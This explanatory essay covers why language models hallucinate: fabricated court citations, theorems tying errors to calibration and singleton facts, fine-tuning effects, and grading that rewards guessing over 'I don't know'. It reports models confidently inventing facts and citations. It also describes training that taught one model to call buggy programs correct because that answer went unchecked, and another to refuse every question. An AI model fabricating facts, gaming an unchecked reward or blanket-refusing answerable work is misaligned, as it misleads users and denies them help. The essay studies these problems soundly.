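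Surveys suggest that using AI output unchecked is common well beyond law. In a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said that they rely on AI output without evaluating it. This is compatible with Kelley and colleagues' finding that most respondents check at least sometimes, since the same person may check one answer and accept the next without checking. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

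*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. References to works that do not exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate puts them at 146,932 in 2025 alone. Authors would have caught most of these by trying to open each work before citing it. Screening by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them, so a second reader, like LoDuca, does not necessarily open the sources either.

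### Looking it up somewhere else

An independent database holds a decision only if a court issued it, whatever a model has written, so a reader can check a citation there without knowing what caused the error. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write the passage and could not explain how the cases got there, and the court never established where they came from. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her for possible discipline. Looking up the two cases would have shown that they did not exist, whether a chatbot, a colleague or a typing error had produced them.

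Looking up a published decision can show that its citation is wrong, which is stronger evidence than a search with no results. The volume and page that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* belong to a real case, *J.D. v. Azar*, so anyone who opened the volume would have found a different case there. Lawyers therefore can't excuse a missing published decision by saying it may be hard to access. That excuse is sometimes true for unpublished decisions, since no database is complete. A safe rule is to leave out any case whose full text nobody on the team has seen.

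For the first step, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free web page, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, that looks up one citation at a time. Developers can use a companion service to check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flag any that are not found.

Confirming that a case exists is not enough, though. Social Science Space (2026) reviewed incidents up to December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. Hicks points out that only a careful reading will show that a real case does not support the point. A lookup would have done little to expose the false quotations that the lawyer in the Delaware brief attributed to real cases. Checking whether a later court has overturned a decision takes another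 tool, usually one that requires a paid subscription.

Most of the work of checking citations is reading the cases. The legal news site Above the Law (2026) describes the traditional method, in which a junior lawyer prints out the cases and checks them meticulously, and a mid-level lawyer then repeats the check. If a brief cites 30 cases, and each takes two minutes to look up and 20 minutes to read the relevant part, then confirming that the cases exist takes an hour, one careful reading takes ten hours, and a second reader brings the total to 21. That could use up much of the time the AI saved. When lawyers skip this work, other people have to do it. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, then the court repeated the search, and the clerk of an appeals court had to confirm that *Varghese* was not one of its decisions.

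Lawyers can also check a chatbot's answers more easily than many other professionals can, because courts publish and number their decisions. An analyst who asks a chatbot for the size of a niche market may find no independent record to compare with the answer. The analyst can then ask for the source and read it, or leave the figure out.

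## Blaming bad data, and a proof that assumes perfect data

The professionals in Kim and colleagues' survey named training data more often than any other cause of hallucinations, and several of the business articles recommend spending money on it. But "bad data" can mean that the training text contains falsehoods, that it lacks the fact the user wants, or that the company's own documents are wrong. If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a firm's new director, the model may have copied the date from a website in its training text, the training text may never have mentioned her birthday, or the chatbot may have repeated a typing error from the personnel files.

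Faulty company documents affect only systems that search them, as some legal research tools do. Falsehoods and gaps in the training text can affect any model, and the evidence on them points to different remedies.

### Falsehoods that people wrote first

Models do copy human errors. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training text makes likely. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% overstates how well the model did, because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were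 both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. A model that fits its training text more closely also reproduces the superstitions in that text more closely, so people who blame the data are right about errors of this kind.

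Lin and colleagues wrote the test to catch GPT-3 out, so the 58% is not an error rate for everyday questions. Of the test's questions, 437 were left after they discarded those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The models also predate most of today's post-training. According to the 2025 preprint from OpenAI, post-training has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues had already thought that training models to do more than imitate web text was more promising than making them larger. So even where the data was at fault, developers made progress without first removing every misconception from the web.

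### From writing an answer to judging one

Even if the training text contained no falsehoods, pretraining would still reward likely text, whether or not it was true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A program can write any number of such sentences from plausible combinations of people, dishes and days, and nearly all of them will be false.

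Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a more general theorem in their 2026 *Nature* paper. They use a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another, to show that writing only valid texts is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. In the judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, half of the cases are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can attempt this task because it gives every text a probability, and texts above a certain cut-off can be labelled valid and the rest errors. A model that never wrote errors, and otherwise matched its training data, would do well at this. So if a model judges badly, it must also write errors, at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges.

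For texts written without a prompt, Theorem 1 is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from, which contains no errors. p̂ is the distribution of the texts that the model writes.
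- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it writes belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the model misjudges if it labels a text x valid when p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise.
- δ measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts that the model labels valid, δ is the difference between p̂(T) and p(T), ignoring the sign. It compares how often the model writes such texts with how often they occur in the training distribution.

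Suppose, for example, that the only possible texts are the 365 sentences that give one person's birthday, and the model has seen none of them. It gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every sentence an error, including the true one. The true sentence makes up half of the judging cases, so err_iiv is one half. T is empty, so δ is zero. The theorem then puts the error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is almost identical.

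The factor of two comes from the way the judging task weights errors. All errors together make up half of the cases, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of them. The model labels an error as valid only if it gives that text a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the judging error rate. The model can also misjudge valid texts by giving them too little probability. If it is calibrated, it writes texts from below the cut-off about as often as they appear in the training distribution. Valid texts below the cut-off can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, so the rest of the probability below the cut-off must fall on errors.

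### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The theorem would be of little use if δ were usually large, because a large δ can cancel the rest of the right-hand side. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it small. If we multiply the probabilities of all the texts in T by a number s, then rescale so that the model's probabilities add up to 1, the slope of the training loss (the average of −log p̂(x)) at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T). The absolute value of this slope is δ. If the model gives texts in T a total probability of 70%, but they make up only 60% of the training distribution, a slightly smaller s will lower the loss. Once training has made all such easy improvements, δ is therefore close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

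Measurements of GPT-4 fit the argument. Kalai and Vempala reproduce an OpenAI chart in which the pretrained model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy, but less closely after reinforcement learning. They caution that calibration on an exam differs from the calibration in their theorem, which concerns the statements a model generates.

### Facts that appear only once

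Theorem 1 applies to errors of every kind, including spelling mistakes, which models seldom make because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Theorem 3 in the *Nature* paper covers arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. It assumes that every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers. It also assumes that each training sample gives either the correct answer or an abstention.

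Kalai and colleagues adapt a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer it has never seen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet on the list. To apply this to facts, Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training samples, N. If a million training samples include 200,000 birthdays that each appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

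Singletons matter because their number indicates how many facts the model has not seen at all. The model will not necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since it can memorise a fact that it has seen once.

In the proof, which is in their supplement, Kalai and colleagues use the fact that training cannot depend on an answer missing from the training data. It makes no difference, then, whether nature chose a person's birthday decades ago or will choose it at random once training is over. No model can judge better than chance whether a date is correct if the date has yet to be chosen. On unseen facts the model therefore misjudges half of the cases on average, and the version of Theorem 1 for prompted questions turns these misjudgements into written errors. The result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

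err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. For birthdays written in a fixed format there are 364 wrong dates. With a singleton rate of 20% and a calibrated model (δ = 0), the formula gives:

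| Training samples (N) | Singleton rate | 2 / 364 | (35 + 6 ln N) / √N | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.55% | 11.79% | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 0.55% | 0.50% | 18.9% |

The last term before δ allows for chance variation in the sample. With fewer than about 330,000 samples, this term is so large that the formula does not guarantee that the model will make any errors. It is close to zero with a billion samples, which is why Kalai and colleagues can say, in round numbers, that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

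A calibrated model need not do much worse than this. Kalai and colleagues construct one that memorises every answer in its training data, picks a random date for everyone else, and abstains on each question as often as the underlying text does. With a billion samples, the same singleton rate and the same number of possible wrong dates, its error rate is at most 20.0%, but it still invents almost one birthday in five despite perfect memory and perfect data.

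More data helps only if it lowers the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections this share stays constant as the collection grows. A larger web crawl repeats some facts but also adds obituaries and town meeting minutes with details that appear nowhere else.

Every country capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and the formula gives no reason to expect errors. Models do seldom get capitals wrong. Because the proof assumes that the text is equally free of falsehoods about capitals and birthdays, the difference in errors comes from how often people write each fact down, not from cleaner data.

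### Testing the singleton relation

Kalai and colleagues cite one experimental test of this relation, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025). Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated. With no singletons, the models generated almost no false records. When every record was a singleton, about half of the generated records were false. Between these extremes, the false share rose roughly linearly with the share of singletons.

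A hallucination rate of 50% can fit the bound even when the singleton rate is 100%, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and these models became less calibrated as singletons became more common. Miao and Kearns report that the exact numbers varied a good deal with the type of model and data, so they draw conclusions only about the direction of the effect.

They then fine-tuned four small, older language models on computer-generated biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer singletons again meant fewer false statements. Because these tests were controlled, it is reasonable to conclude that repetition in the data caused the difference. But the test conditions were very different from those of a commercial chatbot, and the initials and affiliations of the paper's two listed reviewers match those of Kalai and Vempala, whose theory it tests. The evidence would be stronger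 if other groups repeated the work with larger models.

### Why invented references do not fit

The singleton account does not explain the fabrication that got Schwartz into trouble. A typical article appears in reference lists, on its author's web page and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons, yet invented references have been among the most prominent hallucinations. A published court decision is presumably also mentioned in several places.

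Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They say it does not contradict their bound, which is only a minimum, and suggest that a poor model may be to blame. A model can be poor because its design cannot represent the task well, however good the data is. Their example is an older kind of language model that predicted each word from only the previous two. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model's only input is "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half of the time, and cleaning the text would not help.

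The proposed explanation for made-up references is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala had suggested something similar, reasoning that a model's parameters have to encode a great deal besides article titles. Neither paper tests this explanation on references, so it remains a plausible conjecture. If it is right, the sensible remedy is to look references up in a database, even one built entirely from the model's own training text. That would support the remedy suggested by the search-engine belief, but not the belief itself.

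Some requests also have no true answer. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A lawyer's request for a precedent that no court has set has no true answer either, even if the model's training data included every real case a hundred times.

### How a model can escape the theorem

The theorems in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* set a minimum on the errors of calibrated pretrained models, but readers can easily overlook the word "calibrated" in the title. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. For example, if the training text always gives people's birthdays, a model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question never errs but is badly miscalibrated. Its δ is 1, so the inequality's lower bound falls below zero and requires no errors.

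The preprint from OpenAI describes a more useful way to avoid fabrication, which is to connect a fixed list of questions and answers to a calculator. The system would give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so its use would be limited. Post-training can similarly teach a model to say "I don't know", so the theorems do not predict how often a finished chatbot makes things up. That also depends on whether its developers reward abstention or guessing.

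*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable for every model a computer can run. It numbers all such models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer from the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. Answering "I don't know" also counts as wrong, because it differs from the answer defined as correct. The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

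Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, raise a more serious qualification by asking whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. They use "innovation" for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model with any innovation will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, if true statements are rare among plausible ones and the training data gives no hint as to which unseen statements are true. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. These assumptions fit facts such as birthdays, but not sums or anything else a model could work out from what it has learned. They also leave room for abstention, because a model that keeps to statements from its training data has no innovation, and those statements can include "I don't know".

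### Adding missing facts after pretraining

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on their own facts, hoping to fill the gaps they blame for its made-up answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that this can make the model hallucinate more, even when every added fact is true.

They first established which facts the model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, already had. They asked it each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never came up. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the new facts slowly. When they stopped training at the best point, the new facts did little harm, largely because the model had not yet learned most of them. When they continued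 training until it had learned all the facts, accuracy fell. With a dataset in which half the facts were unknown, it dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts lost far more accuracy. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8%.

The damage spread to unrelated subjects. Learning where places are could make the model worse at identifying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that fine-tuning had taught the model to give answers with no basis in what it had learned before. They tested only one model, on short factual questions.

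Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in three newer open models, where accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. But they explained it differently: new facts apparently interfere with similar ones that the model has already stored. The researchers taught a model made-up facts, some about invented places with realistic names and others about places labelled with random strings of characters. With realistic names, losses grew with the number of facts, but even a million facts about random labels caused almost none. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If the model were learning a general habit of unfounded answering, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm.

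This suggests a better way to add facts. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model during fine-tuning for moving too far from an earlier copy's answers. The loss of existing knowledge shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. The three models were small by current standards, so a company should still test for lost knowledge after fine-tuning a larger one. Retrieval avoids this risk because it leaves the model unchanged.

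### Which data work helps

Repeating facts instead of finding new ones can reduce false statements, but in Miao and Kearns's experiments the effect depended on the model and the timing. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in one small model's training, the share of false statements in its free writing fell by about 40%. They argue that this challenges the common practice of removing duplicates when cleaning a dataset. The benefit was much smaller for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Early repetition cut its false statements by 8–10%, and late repetition increased them.

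Repetition also may not help someone with a specific question. It works by making the model more likely to write about facts it has learned well. That improves a biography when the prompt doesn't name anyone, but a well-learned fact about someone else doesn't help a user who asks about the new director. In the experiment that produced the 40% reduction, accuracy on prompted questions stayed roughly the same after the repetition.

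Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text would not remove the bound in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which already allows for training text with plenty of abstentions. Those abstentions reflect what the writers did not know, which has little to do with what the model has failed to learn. For example, people announcing a birthday rarely write "I don't know" about the date, but a model may still fail to learn it.

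Gekhman and colleagues tried a version fitted to the model. They took the half-and-half mixture and replaced the answers to all the unknown questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, it was right on about 36%, wrong on about 22% and abstained on about 41%. The model trained on the real answers was right on 43% and wrong on 57%, even at its best stopping point. Relabelling therefore cut the error rate by more than half and lowered accuracy by about seven points. A company that fears a false answer more than a missing one should prefer the relabelled version. Relabelling doesn't clean the data, since the answers it replaced were true.

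Cleaning the data still helps with copied falsehoods, especially on subjects where the training text repeats a misconception but also contains the correct answer. It helps less with facts that hardly anyone mentions. If the only page with the director's birthday has it wrong, deleting the page stops the model from copying that date. The model then has to guess among 365 dates, unless someone supplies the right one or trains it to answer "I don't know."

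## Two OpenAI models and the grading that rewards guessing

What developers reward in post-training and which tests they use to compare versions partly determine whether a finished chatbot admits that it doesn't know the director's birthday. Some of the engineering students came close to this explanation when they wrote that a chatbot answers because it has to. OpenAI's post on hallucination illustrates the point by comparing two of its models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. This test has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president.

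The percentages below come from the post. The scores are totals per 100 questions, with one point added for each correct answer and 0, 1 or 3 points deducted for each wrong one.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
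| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher, but it gives almost three times as many false answers. The two models tie if each wrong answer loses 2/49 of a point, and any larger penalty reverses the ranking. Anyone who prefers o4-mini must therefore think that a false answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

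With a penalty of 1 or 3, a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both models. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time (22 out of 48), which is below the 50% needed to break even if a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. These are hard questions, and a model would do better on easier ones. But a buyer couldn't tell from an accuracy score that either model could do more harm than good.

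### Why guessing wins

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, however unsure the model is. They assume that each question has a finite list of plausible responses, at least one of which would earn the point. The model may not know which one, but the probabilities it gives to each response being correct must add up to at least 1. At least one response therefore has some chance of being correct, so giving it earns more than zero on average, while abstaining earns zero.

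Guessing a random date for an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses can expect about 3 points and 997 false answers, while a model that says it doesn't know scores zero. The proof also covers models that can search. OpenAI's preprint notes that binary grading still rewards a guess when a search doesn't produce a confident answer.

Deducting points for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right. The expected score for answering is

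p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if this is positive. Rearranging gives p × (1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. It is 0% with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t / (1 − t). The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3. Researchers call this threshold rule Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on systems that can decline to classify an input.

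An examiner can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving t points for an abstention. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns scores of 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L, so an exam that gives 75% credit for a blank is equivalent to one that deducts three points for an error. Several large human exams deduct points for errors or used to, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the rules before they start.

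### An assistant whose mistakes cost nine times as much

Suppose a company uses an assistant to answer employees' questions about its policies. Each correct answer saves $2 of staff time, and each wrong one costs $18 to fix. The penalty for a wrong answer is 9 times the reward for a correct one, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. At 80%, an answer loses $2 on average (0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $18), while at 95% it gains $1.

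The threshold applies to each question separately, which an average can hide. Suppose the assistant answers 900 questions about holidays with 97% accuracy and 100 about pensions with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 93.3%, above the 90% threshold. But the holiday answers gain $1,260 and the pension answers lose $600, leaving $660. If the assistant sent every pension question to a person instead, the share of all 1,000 questions it answers correctly would fall to 87.3%, but the company would gain almost twice as much, before paying that person.

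### Which tests give credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how common binary grading is by looking at four influential leaderboards, two of which combine existing tests. After removing duplicates, they had ten tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model that reports it can't find a repair gets the same score as one that submits a faulty repair.

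The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know". The instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which could describe "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations. Language models also grade several of the other tests, and they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

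The survey covers a small number of popular tests as of June 2025, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating that year. Some tests outside that group reward abstention. HELM, one of the projects surveyed, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but puts it on a separate safety leaderboard. According to the survey, developers compete mainly on the other tests. OpenAI and Google publish results on several of the ten tests surveyed when they release models.

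### What changes when the question states the scoring

If a test penalizes errors without stating the penalty, a model can't tell when to guess, just as a student couldn't. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state how errors and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess or abstain according to the stated scoring, so nobody has to agree on a single penalty for all purposes.

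They tested the idea in February 2026 by asking whether a developer who looked only at the score would adopt a simple method for reducing fabrication. The model answers the question twice and compares its answers. If it judges them consistent, it gives the user the first one; otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the check. Each pair in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. The penalty-1 score is accuracy minus the error rate.

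| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

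The error rate is accuracy minus the penalty-1 score. When the questions didn't state the scoring, the check cut Gemini's error rate from about 28% to 9%, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, Grok's from 47% to 15% and Claude's from 30% to 20%. But it also lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every score in the table.

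The reversal is less dramatic than it looks. Even with the scoring unstated, the check had the better penalty-1 score, so a penalty alone is enough to favour it. The small gains in accuracy with the scoring stated came from a change in method. When the question told the models never to abstain, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding inconsistent ones. Open rubrics also keep a cautious model from losing on accuracy, because it can guess when the scoring rewards guessing.

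When the questions didn't state the scoring, Claude trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on accuracy. When they included an instruction for both models to guess, the gap shrank to 4 points, so most of the original gap reflected Claude's greater willingness to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison of the two smaller OpenAI models and got somewhat different figures from those in the company's post. Without a stated rubric, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and the newer model 16.0%. With an instruction to guess, the newer model led by 21.8% to 20.2%. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, which added 5.8 points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of the earlier abstentions had avoided errors.

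The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four larger models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

### How post-training rewards confident answers

Leaderboards affect a model indirectly, by influencing which versions developers release. Post-training changes the model directly and can reward confident answers in two ways.

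One is through human raters, who compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters are biased against hedging, that bias can pass to the reward model and then to the chatbot.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters marked down expressions of doubt, though they did not favour emphatic wording such as "I'm certain". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to drop "I think" from its answers, even when the doubt was justified.

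Reward models also appear to respond to confidence itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models preferred the versions with higher scores, even for answers that people had rejected. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the newer reward models tested still preferred wrong answers stated directly over hedged ones.

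Automatic rewards can also discourage abstention, even though they don't depend on anyone's preferences. GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer each question several times, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes above-average answers more likely.

If a model attempts a question eight times, it might give one right answer and five wrong ones, and say "I don't know" twice. Binary grading scores the right answer 1 and everything else 0, so the average reward is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above that average, and the other seven responses, including the abstentions, are 0.125 below it. Training therefore makes the abstentions less likely, even though five of the model's six answers were wrong. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the average is −0.5. The abstentions still score 0, which is now 0.5 above the average, so training makes them more likely.

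Experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. *KARL* (2026) reports that binary rewards improved accuracy but entirely suppressed abstention, which led to high hallucination rates. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a related problem in software. They ask a model whether a program contains a bug. If the model says yes, it has to supply an input that makes the program fail, which a computer can check. They leave the answer "correct" unchecked, to represent cases where the available tests miss the bug. Calling a buggy program correct therefore always earns a reward, while looking for the bug earns one only sometimes. When the reward for finding a bug was too low given the model's success rate, training could teach it to call almost everything correct.

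### Paying a model to abstain

If rewards can teach a model to guess, they should also be able to teach it to stop guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion). The questions were multiple-choice, from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The reward for abstaining, r, ranged from −0.5 to 0.3. By the same algebra as before, a model should answer if its chance of being right is above (1 + r) / 2.

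| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The top row matches the formula's prediction. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining at that row's threshold, and neither model abstained. In the bottom row, Granite learned to refuse every question, while Qwen cut its errors to about 10%.

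Qwen also gave fewer correct answers after this training, however. Before it, with the "I don't know" option available, the model had been right on 65.4% of the questions and wrong on 27.3%. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, the two versions score about the same (38.1 points per 100 questions before training, 37.7 after). If a wrong answer loses three times as many, the trained version scores 17.1 and the earlier one −16.5. Training with a reward of 0 lowered accuracy by almost ten points and left the error rate unchanged. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

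On open-ended mathematics problems, rewarding abstention failed for a different reason. Granite almost never replied "I don't know", so the training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. The model became more accurate but still never abstained. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", errors fell from 54% to 26%, but accuracy also fell, from 46% to 35%.

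Granite refused everything, and later work has concentrated on preventing this. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it can happen to a model that still knows many of the answers. If answering every question would lose the model points on average, training makes it less likely to answer any question, including those it would get right. Developers normally add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but both this pull and the reward signal are multiplied by a × (1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no push to start again.

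The developer may not notice, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress. In Che and colleagues' experiments, it took models at most ten training steps to stop answering questions that they could still solve. Their proof covers simplified models, not ordinary chatbots, but Jha and colleagues' results fit it. Granite, which answered 47% of the questions correctly before training, abstained heavily at thresholds of 50% and 65%, while Qwen, which answered 67% correctly, did not.

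Che and colleagues also found that the size of the penalty can have no effect in a common version of GRPO, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If one of eight attempts is a wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, training discourages that answer equally whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The company that needs a 90% threshold would then get a model trained towards 50%.

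Researchers have proposed several fixes. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, sets the reward for refusing separately for each question, making it higher when the model usually fails and lower when it usually succeeds. A further adjustment is meant to keep the model from refusing everything. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. During training, it abstained more on those questions and answered more of the answerable ones correctly, so improving one does not always worsen the other. Unlike a question about an obscure birthday, however, an unanswerable question contains signs that the model should decline it.

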